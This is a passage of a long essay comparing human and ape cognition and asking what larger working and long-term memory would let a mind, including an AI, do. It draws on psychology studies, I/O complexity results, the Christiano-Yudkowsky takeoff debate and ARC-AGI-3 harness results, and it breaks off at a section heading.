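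In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, the psychologist Edward Wasserman (2008) replied that Penn and colleagues might be too quick to dismiss what animals can do, and that nobody yet knew how relational thought develops in children. Later evidence supports him to some extent. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite experiments in which crows and monkeys passed simple versions of the matching test. Chimpanzees do better at it after learning to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". The tokens probably turn a hard comparison between two relations into an easy one between two tokens, which is a form of chunking. Children under four also tend to succeed only when an adult gives them a word for the relation.

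Other replies accepted the gap but explained it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) argued that relational ability and language strengthen each other, since people use analogies to learn words and then use those words to notice new relations. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether the gap comes from symbol systems outside the head, such as number words and writing. Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) proposed that the missing link between animal and human thought is a working memory that can rearrange how its contents fit together. If they are right, reasoning about relations may depend on the same capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi think made the difference.

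The boundary between ape and human problem-solving can be blurred. In one experiment, researchers put a peanut in a tall, narrow tube fixed in place, so that the only way to get it out was to add water until it floated to the top. When the tube already held some water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees solved the problem by fetching water in their mouths and spitting it in. About 17% of four-year-old children and 50% of six-year-olds solved a similar version with a jug. When the tube was dry, none of the 23 chimpanzees or the four-year-olds succeeded, but a third of the six-year-olds did. The methods differed a little, but these chimpanzees did about as well as the four-year-olds and worse than the six-year-olds.

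### Children, apes and culture

The third explanation is that humans became powerful by learning from one another. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared this explanation with the theory that humans have greater general intelligence. They gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of test by about the same amount.

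| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

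The children were far better than the chimpanzees at learning by watching, but the chimpanzees beat them at using a stick to reach a reward, by 74% to 23%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which let children learn what their group already knows. That knowledge then improves everything else they do.

One weakness is that a human gave all the tests, though Herrmann and colleagues say earlier studies found no sign that this mattered. The children did better on three of the four tests of cause and effect, but tool use lowered their average. The researchers therefore allowed that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts and wishes.

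The participants' ages are a more serious limitation. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. Read and colleagues describe a later study of children and apes who were all between two and four. At two, the two groups did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children then improved each year while the apes did not. Both Herrmann's theory and the capacity theory predict this, the first because children use what they learn from others to understand the physical world, and the second because children learn faster in general.

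Raising apes in human company is a better way to tell the two apart. In one study, a bonobo and a child both learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing that began when they were two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but had trouble when one request mentioned two objects. So exposure to human culture is not enough; the learner must also differ in some way. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that learning by watching demands a lot of capacity because the demonstrator sets the pace.

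But a better learner still needs something to learn. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are smart because of a "cultural brain" shared across communities and generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2024), which he wrote with Michael Muthukrishna, argues that raw computing power is not the source of human intelligence. This is probably too strong, given what happened to the bonobo, but archaeology suggests that brains alone explain little of what has changed in the last 40,000 years. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares sequences of marks made by hunter-gatherers in central Europe with the earliest forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, some 35,000 years later. The two could have carried about the same amount of information. No one can tell how much the marks actually meant, but their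 makers apparently had the capacity for a system like the Mesopotamian one long before there were cities or accounts to keep.

The most plausible account combines capacity and culture. Somewhat larger capacity let our ancestors learn more from each other than they forgot, so knowledge began to accumulate, and natural selection then favoured those who could absorb more of it. This resembles the earlier model in which a chain of ideas grows without limit once each idea leads to more than one other. If this account is right, humans crossed a threshold that depended on groups as much as on individual minds.

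### Just smart enough for civilisation

People look extremely intelligent beside other primates. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests measuring human intelligence instead on a scale from zero to whatever is physically possible, and argues that people would look less impressive there. The best-known reason to expect this comes from evolution. Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence*, and Ruthenis later gave a version of it in reply to DragonGod.

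Evolution takes hundreds of thousands of years to change a brain much, while a culture can change completely in a few centuries. The first species able to build a civilisation will therefore tend to do so before its brain has improved much further. Humans were that species, so we are probably close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and that level is unlikely to also be the maximum possible.

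The timing complicates this account. People had brains of roughly modern size about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for most of that time something else must have been missing, perhaps a stable climate, enough people or enough accumulated knowledge. Humans may therefore have been well above the minimum. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* also questions the assumption that humans were just the first species to become advanced enough, and proposes that higher intelligence may hold back its own evolution. If so, the fact that humans were first is weak evidence of how low the minimum is.

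Still, there is no sign that human brains stopped growing because more capacity would have been useless. A brain uses a lot of energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neither fact limits a computer, so there is good reason to expect that memory, speed and learning can go beyond human levels.

This argument does not show that there is another threshold above us. Someone who shares Deutsch's belief in a single jump to universality can accept every step and still deny that it would be a coincidence for the first civilised species to be at the highest level. The first people to write numbers with place value were beginners, but they could already write every whole number. Similarly, if civilisation requires universality, and universality has no higher level, then humans could be just smart enough for civilisation and still be able to understand anything.

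The ape evidence offers limited support for that position. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, apes miss a whole class of patterns because they cannot hold four or more items together, and it would be odd if being able to hold forty or four hundred revealed no further patterns. They say that some rules are too long or complex for people to comprehend. A defender of a single jump can answer that people, unlike apes, use paper to hold the extra items. But people might then follow a rule on paper without understanding it, like the chimpanzee trained to run a universal machine. We also cannot infer from one past jump how many are possible.

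### Christiano and Yudkowsky

People also use the comparison between humans and apes to predict how quickly AI will overtake humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that human evolution is evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. Our ancestors' brains grew three or four times larger without a radically new design, and each further improvement did not take vastly longer to evolve, yet their abilities grew immensely. He thinks AI could likewise go from modest to overwhelming abilities after a fairly small change.

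Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, replied to this kind of argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He accepted that chimpanzees are far worse than humans at technology although their brains are only about three times smaller. But he argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture. When evolution began to favour these abilities, some simple changes that would greatly improve them were therefore still available. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the simple improvements early and progress more smoothly.

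For example, a phone maker that has never worked on waterproofing might make its phones far more waterproof in a year by adding a rubber seal. A company that has worked on the problem for ten years has already added the seal and can expect only smaller gains.

The two still disagreed when they debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky's view is that even in humans, evolution selected for things like making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the ability to build rockets and go to the Moon came as a by-product. Similarly, developers train AI on one task, such as predicting text, and get other abilities they did not directly aim for. Steady improvement at the trained task could therefore bring sudden improvement in the other abilities.

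Our ancestors' brains grew gradually over roughly three million years, and for more than a million of those years people made the same basic kind of hand axe. Farming, writing and engines all came in the last half a per cent of the period. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that a smooth change in brains can have abrupt effects. But the long delay between brains reaching modern size and these inventions suggests that culture accounts for much of the abruptness. If so, the record supports Christiano, because AI systems learn from human culture from the start and so cannot make the same jump by gaining it later.

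Christiano's argument depends on developers noticing weak early forms of an ability and deciding they are worth improving. That seems likely for skills they can test and sell, such as programming, and less likely for ones they don't think to measure. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that as neural networks grow, performance improves smoothly on some tasks and jumps on others, though researchers disagree about how much this matters.

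The disagreement is also narrower than the words "smooth" and "sudden" suggest. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

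## What would a larger working memory make possible?

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right about apes, our ancestors began to notice new patterns when they could hold a few more items in mind. A mind with much more working memory than ours might likewise notice patterns that we miss. How much it would gain depends partly on how well people already work around the limits of their own memory.

### About four things at once

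The traditional figure of seven items comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), but Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) puts the underlying limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items. In an experiment by Zhijian Chen and Cowan (2009), people learned some words in pairs and others singly, then tried to recall lists of these words while repeating "the" aloud, which stopped them from silently rehearsing. They remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs.

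Remembering a list is easier than working out how its items affect one another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) therefore measured the difficulty of a thought by how many variables a person has to consider together. "An elephant is larger than a mouse" relates two things, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 relates three, and the proportion 2/3 = 6/9 relates four. They proposed that an adult can consider at most about four variables together.

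Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose fertiliser adds 4 kilograms to a tomato crop in watered beds but only 1 kilogram in dry ones. The interaction between fertiliser and water is then 3 kilograms. If that interaction is 3 kilograms in the sun but only 1 in the shade, there is a three-way interaction with light. If the gap between sun and shade differs between clay and sandy soil, the interaction is four-way, and if the effect of soil on that gap differs between two varieties of tomato, it is five-way. With two options for each variable, a graph of a two-way interaction needs four bars, and a graph of a five-way interaction needs 32.

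The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) tested 30 academics. They saw bar graphs with incomplete written descriptions and had to complete the descriptions to match the graphs. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. One typical comment was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions they did no better than chance.

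This was one small study with one kind of material, and reading 32 bars and a long sentence also strains vision and verbal memory. The participants were used to difficult reasoning, though, so most people would probably not do better.

Halford said that all the levels of complexity were "logically possible" but not all were "cognitively manageable", which is close to the distinction between what is possible in principle and in practice. He went too far when he added that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, since mathematicians prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions. Anyone who can subtract can work out a five-way interaction on paper. They find the difference between the bars in each of the 16 pairs, then the eight differences between those differences, and so on until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, or about a minute and a half at three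 seconds each. But they may get the right number without any sense of how the five variables work together.

### Ideas that do not fit

DragonGod accepted that some ideas are too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, but thought pen and paper could make up for this. But someone who goes through a large structure piece by piece might miss a pattern that no single piece contains.

For example, suppose a lamp has five switches and is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who looks at any four switches can't tell from them whether the lamp is on, because flipping the fifth always turns it on or off. They could study every group of four for years and conclude that the lamp goes on and off at random. Someone who can take in all five at once has a chance of seeing the rule.

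However, a person can also discover this rule with very little working memory, by counting the switches that are up, which requires keeping track of only one number. Even if the five switches were hidden among a hundred, a mathematician who had recorded a little over a hundred random settings of the switches could usually find the right five by solving a set of simultaneous equations, without testing all 75 million groups of five. The right concept makes extra memory unnecessary, but someone has to think of it first, and a mind that could see the pattern directly might not need the concept.

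Mathematics has much larger structures that people know only in pieces. One is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks in the algebra of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians built the proof over several decades, in hundreds of articles totaling more than ten thousand pages. Specialists have checked the parts, but probably nobody has ever held the whole argument in mind. A mind with enough working memory to do so might see a much shorter proof. It might also find that no shorter proof exists, in which case the extra memory would do little more than let it check the proof faster.

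### Do people with more capacity reason better?

People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer. Psychologists often measure working memory by asking people to check a series of sums while remembering letters that appear between the sums. They measure fluid intelligence with reasoning tests, such as completing a pattern of shapes. In 2005, researchers disagreed sharply about how strongly working memory and fluid intelligence are connected.

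Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, which here is about 23%. In a reply, *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs*, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway (2005) reanalysed 14 data sets from more than 3,100 young adults and found a typical correlation of 0.72, or about half the variation shared. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues, in a second reply, estimated the correlation at 0.85.

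Much of the difference comes from the method. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between individual tests, and every test also measures something of its own, such as being quick at sums, which lowers the correlations. Kane and colleagues estimated the ability common to several memory tests and the ability common to several reasoning tests, then correlated the two. This is a better way to test whether the underlying abilities are related, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. But even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, so reasoning ability and working memory are not the same thing.

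A correlation also doesn't show that more working memory causes better reasoning. Kane and his co-authors thought that both depend largely on the ability to control attention. And the samples contain only people, most of whom can hold between three and five items, so even a perfect correlation within that range wouldn't show what a mind that held four hundred could do.

Experiments that fill up part of a person's working memory are better evidence about causes. In the 1970s, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to remember a string of digits while judging whether simple sentences about the order of two letters were true. With eight digits to remember, people took up to about 50% longer but still made mistakes only about 5% of the time. So losing some capacity slows reasoning, though these problems were easy enough to solve with the capacity that remained.

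### Can people train it?

If working memory limits reasoning, people who enlarge their working memory should get better at reasoning. Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) claimed to have shown this in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*. Their participants practised the dual n-back. Every three seconds, a square appeared somewhere on a screen and a voice read out a letter. Participants had to respond whenever the position or the letter matched the one n steps earlier, and the computer raised n as they improved. Groups practised for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days. They improved more on reasoning tests than people who had not trained, and those who had trained for longer improved more.

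The untrained people had nothing to do between the two reasoning tests, so the trained participants may have improved partly because they expected to or were more motivated. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) collected 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training. Overall, training improved scores on other working memory tests. But when researchers gave the comparison group a different activity, there was no convincing evidence that working memory training improved reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. The studies with the largest gains in working memory did not show larger gains in these other skills.

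This is strong evidence against the training programmes, but weaker evidence against the idea that capacity limits reasoning. The programmes may have taught people tricks for memory tests without increasing their capacity. S.F., a student in a study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980), is an extreme example. After about 230 hours of practice, he could remember 79 digits, up from seven. He was a keen runner and turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for a mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

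No one has yet given a healthy adult a substantially larger working memory and measured what happens to their reasoning. Brain injuries provide some evidence about what happens when working memory shrinks. One stroke survivor wrote that for a while they could repeat back only two or three items. They could not solve logic puzzles with even one level of indirection, and often lost the topic of a sentence halfway through. Their reasoning recovered as their memory did. But this is only one person's account, and they acknowledged that the stroke had damaged other abilities too.

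### What chunks and paper cost

S.F. used chunking, as did Chen and Cowan's participants. Miller also described how the psychologist Sidney Smith taught himself to chunk binary digits by renaming groups of them. In a simple version, 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on up to 111, which becomes 7. The twelve digits 110101011001 then become 6531, which is much easier to remember. With longer groups, Smith could repeat back about 40 binary digits. But he had to practise until the renaming was almost automatic, and other people who had studied the code for only a few minutes improved much less than he expected.

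A person therefore has to learn a chunk before using it. Experts have learned a huge number of chunks in their own fields, but these are little help in a new field, where nobody knows yet which items belong together.

Another drawback of chunking is that it makes room by hiding relations, and a problem may depend on one of them. Halford and colleagues use speed as an example. A driver can treat speed as a single quantity and read it off a dial. But to work out what happens to speed when the distance doubles and the time stays the same, the driver has to unpack it into distance and time, and then needs room for three variables. A mind with a larger working memory could leave more of its chunks unpacked.

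Paper has the opposite strengths. It can hold almost any amount of new material that nobody has learned to chunk. The stroke survivor recalled that, about two weeks into recovery, they reinvented the idea of making a list and "suddenly became indescribably smarter". Written steps can also extend what a fixed system can compute, as the results on transformers with scratchpads confirm. But people can think only about what is in their heads, so they have to know what to look for on the page and keep reading it back, which takes time.

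### Small fast memory, large slow memory

In *I/O Complexity*, Hong Jia-Wei and H. T. Kung (1981) calculated how much of this going back and forth a computer must do if it has a small fast memory that holds M numbers and a slow memory of unlimited size. The computer can calculate only with numbers in its fast memory, much as a person with a notebook can think only about what is in working memory.

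One of their results concerns multiplying two matrices, here square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. To find each entry of the answer, the computer multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adds up the results. The answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the whole job takes n³ multiplications.

Suppose n is 100, so the job takes a million multiplications. If the fast memory holds only three numbers, one of them has to be the running total, so the computer reads two numbers for each multiplication, or two million in all. If the fast memory holds 300 numbers, the computer can load a 10-by-10 block from each matrix and keep 100 running totals. Each of the 200 numbers in the two blocks is used in ten multiplications, so one load is enough for 1,000 multiplications. The job now takes only 200,000 reads.

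| Numbers the fast memory holds | Size of block | Reads from slow memory | Time at three seconds a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 2,000,000 | 69 days |
| 300 | 10 × 10 | 200,000 | 7 days |
| 30,000 | 100 × 100 | 20,000 | 17 hours |

Each hundredfold increase in fast memory cuts the reads tenfold. Hong and Kung proved that reordering the work cannot do fundamentally better than this, because the number of transfers must grow at least in proportion to n³/√M. A later version of the proof is easier to follow:

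1. Divide the job into phases, each with M transfers between the two memories.
2. In one phase, the computer can use at most 2M numbers from each matrix, namely the M it may have started with and the M it may have read since. For a similar reason it can work on at most 2M running totals.
3. Picture the n³ multiplications as small cubes that together make up one large cube. The three numbers that each multiplication involves are the small cube's shadows on three walls.
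4. A theorem in geometry states that if a set of small cubes casts a shadow of at most 2M squares on each wall, the set contains at most (2M)^(3/2) cubes, which is about 2.8 × M√M. So the computer can do no more multiplications than that in one phase.
5. The job therefore needs at least about n³/(2.8 × M√M) phases. Each has M transfers, so the total is at least about n³/(2.8 × √M).

In the last row of the table, both matrices and all the running totals fit in the fast memory, so the computer reads each number only once. More memory beyond that would not help.

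A person's saving on the whole job would be smaller than the table suggests, because they would also have to do the million multiplications. At three seconds each, these take 35 days whatever the size of their working memory. A hundredfold larger working memory would cut the total from about 104 days to 42, but another hundredfold increase would only cut it to just over 35. The saving would be greater if finding a number took much longer than multiplying it, as it easily might in a thick notebook.

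This difference is purely practical, since someone with three spaces and enough paper can compute every product that someone with 30,000 can. The size of the difference depends on the task. A larger fast memory doesn't help with adding up a long list, because the computer reads each number only once. For the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into its frequencies, Hong and Kung showed that the transfers grow as n log n/log M. Increasing the fast memory from a thousand numbers to a hundred thousand would cut the transfers by only about 40%.

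The difference can be far larger without slow memory such as paper. Someone who runs out of room must then drop an intermediate result and work it out again later. Wolfgang Paul and Robert Tarjan (1978) proved that for some calculations, cutting the memory by a constant factor increases the number of steps exponentially. Paper therefore removes the most drastic effects of a small working memory, as DragonGod supposed, but the work is still slower than it would be with a larger one.

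### Looking for connections

Matrix multiplication is an easy test for a small memory because the method specifies exactly which numbers to bring together. A researcher looking for a new idea usually doesn't know which facts to combine.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 notes, and four of them suggest a discovery only when all four are considered together. There are about 41 billion groups of four. If the researcher can hold four notes in mind, each note they fetch completes at most one new group, so they need about 41 billion fetches to see every group. At three seconds each, this would take nearly 4,000 years. A mind with room for 400 notes could divide the 1,000 notes into ten batches of 100 and hold four batches at a time. There are only 210 ways to choose four batches, so by swapping one batch at a time, this mind could see every group of four with about 21,000 fetches, which would take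 less than 18 hours. Room for 100 times as many notes reduces the number of fetches by a factor of about two million, far more than the tenfold saving for matrices.

Yet a mind can hold four notes without noticing that they fit together. If the larger mind examined one group a second, it would still need about 1,300 years. It gains the full advantage only if it can compare a great many combinations at once. That requires processing power, which may be why the human limit is so low. Comparing every pair of items takes 6 comparisons for four items and 79,800 for 400. If the brain checks combinations of every size, the total rises from 16 to a number with 121 digits.

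Real researchers narrow the search by following hunches, using indexes and asking colleagues, and this may bring the right four notes together within a week. So the example exaggerates the human disadvantage when people have a good idea of where to look, and is more realistic for fields in which nobody does.

### One AI model with two kinds of memory

A test from September 2026 shows how much memory handling can affect an AI system's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information stays available to the model from one move to the next.

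In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but these came from different settings for how much the model reasons.

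| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. ARC Prize found that, on the combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

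The model was the same in both columns, so the gap must come from the harness. This is good evidence for a practical version of the memory argument, because a system can have all the ability a task requires and still fail often when it loses track of its earlier work. Two other models also showed a gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with one and 49.8% without.

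It is harder to say what kind of memory made the difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but its explanation is plausible. OpenAI also says the model could take in about the same amount of text at once in both cases, so the improvement came from filling that space with more useful material.

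So the two harnesses don't give a good comparison of small and large working memories. The standard harness is more like making a chess player leave the room after each move and return with only a few notes. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the standard harness's lower score may come from the unfamiliar setup. The adapter both preserves hidden reasoning and condenses the history, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. With reasoning set to "none", the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve in that case, so the condensed history may have been very important.

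Other harnesses add more than memory. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but TNW treats such harnesses as part of an assembled system, not part of the model. A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a game. The Decoder reports that with a hand-crafted harness, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Memory tools are also not enough by themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness from May 2026 that offered memory and code execution but scored only 5.2% on the public games.

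The human results make it even harder to draw conclusions about capacity. People can solve all of the games, and participants in ARC Prize's controlled tests had no scratch pad. They presumably held only about four items in working memory and grouped what they learned into chunks as they played. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. Astra was more efficient, but because people can already solve these games, the result cannot show whether a larger working memory would let a mind understand something that people could not.

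## What would a larger long-term memory make possible?

Chunking relieves working memory only because long-term memory already holds the chunks. A mind that stored many more chunks could recognise what to do in situations that other minds have to work through step by step, and it could connect facts from more subjects than any one person has time to learn.

### Recognition in place of search

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. His advantage therefore came from recognizing patterns he had learned, such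 as a castled king behind a row of pawns, rather than from a better general memory.

In the same year, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns, based on how many their computer model would need to recall positions as well as a master does. Fernand Gobet and Simon (2000) later used a more detailed model and estimated about 300,000. Nobody has counted the patterns a real player knows, so the accuracy of both estimates depends on how closely the models resemble people.

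Patterns are valuable because they shrink a search. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so someone who knows only the rules and wants to look four moves ahead has to consider 35⁴ sequences, or about 1.5 million. A player who sees that only three moves are worth considering each time has to consider only 81. If that player considered 1.5 million sequences, they could look twelve moves ahead. DragonGod suspected that extra resources would achieve little because many searches grow too quickly, but good patterns, unlike extra speed, slow that growth.

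A chess program from Google DeepMind shows how far recognition can go. Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 10 million games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had rated the possible moves. The transformer chose moves without searching through future positions, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. However, Stockfish had to search to rate the moves, so the transformer was reusing the stored results of a huge amount of search. A large memory has no such results to draw on in a field where nobody has done the search yet.

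### Estimating how far AI could go

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) uses research on experts to ask how much better than people an AI could become. Sotala draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that novices tend to deliberate over their options, while experts usually recognise a situation and know at once what to do. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because something felt wrong, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The lieutenant attributed the feeling to extrasensory perception, but the room was too hot and too quiet for the kitchen fire he had expected, because the fire was in a basement he did not know about.

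Experts learn such patterns through practice with feedback, and some jobs provide very little of it. Sotala cites a list by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and court judges perform badly. A larger memory would not help a stockbroker much if there are no reliable patterns to store. But Sotala points out that whether a subject seems predictable depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, so a more capable mind might find patterns in subjects that now seem unpredictable.

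Sotala divides expertise into patterns and the mental simulations that people build from them. According to Klein, these simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. Sotala notes that "superforecasters", the best performers in a large forecasting tournament, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their many predictions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Sotala infers that an AI might predict much better than people if it could consider just a few more factors.

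That inference is shaky, because superforecasters may also have been more careful, or better at changing their minds. Sotala gave no figure for AI's likely advantage over people and called it "unclear". He was more specific about mathematics, where much of the skill lies in recognising which known method might help. The theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking. He thought that a system trained on a large enough library of methods and worked proofs might develop superhuman mathematical intuition.

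### Facts that never meet

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that a discovery can lie unnoticed in published papers. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, he compared two sets of medical articles. About 25 reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and helps blood vessels relax. About 34 others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood to the fingers, tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tighten too easily. Together, the articles suggested that fish oil might help these patients. But the two groups of researchers did not cite each other, and apparently nobody had made the connection.

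Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial. They chilled patients' hands to bring on attacks, before and after several weeks of supplements. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, 5 of 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but Swanson, who had no medical training, had found a treatment worth testing just by reading.

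A mind that knew both fields would have an advantage because it could combine more facts. Two specialists who each know 1,000 facts can form 999,000 pairs between them without leaving their own fields. One person who knew all 2,000 facts could form 1,999,000 pairs, and the extra million would each join a fact from one field to a fact from the other. Most of them would be worthless, so this person would also need good judgement about which to pursue.

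In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that such people are becoming rarer because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier of a subject, and so must train for longer or specialise more narrowly. American patents from the late twentieth century show both trends. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and their chance of switching fields fell by about 6% per decade. Team size grew by about 17% per decade. Jones also found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors were about eight years older when they began producing their major ideas at the end of the century than at the beginning. A scarcity of jobs could partly explain the longer training, but not why inventors changed fields less often.

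The burden may not come from a shortage of storage, since people don't have to forget chemistry to learn law. Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated that people add only about two bits per second to long-term memory and accumulate about a billion bits in a lifetime, or about 125 megabytes. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that people run out of time to learn before they run out of space. An AI would therefore gain at least as much from learning quickly and copying what another AI has learned as from a larger memory.

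### People with exceptional memories

A larger long-term memory does not seem to be enough to make someone a better thinker. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria spent about thirty years studying a man he called S., who could repeat long lists of words and numbers, sometimes more than fifteen years after hearing them. But when Luria gave him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, S. memorised it as a series of vivid images and did not notice the pattern. He also had trouble with metaphors and abstract ideas, because each word called up a picture that distracted him from the meaning.

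People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2017) tested them on attention, verbal fluency, planning and other abilities, and found only modest advantages on a few tests. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, reportedly memorised thousands of books on many subjects, but he needed his father's help with everyday tasks and is not known for any discovery.

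These cases are good evidence that memory alone does not produce good reasoning, but weaker evidence that more memory would add nothing to a mind that already reasons well. Most of what S. remembered was arbitrary, and remembering what one ate on a particular day does not help with physics. Peek's knowledge was more relevant, but he was born without the main connection between the two halves of his brain. A better test would be to give a brilliant scientist the knowledge of several others, which nobody has been able to do.

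Libraries raise a similar doubt, since they already hold far more than anyone can remember. But a library does not help with recognition, because a lieutenant in a burning house has no time to look anything up. It also gives only limited help with combining facts. The articles on fish oil and Raynaud's had been in libraries for years, and a doctor could have found them in an afternoon, but only if they had thought to search for both. Swanson did find them with the help of a database, so a larger memory would have made the connection easier to find but was not essential.

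### Patel's objection

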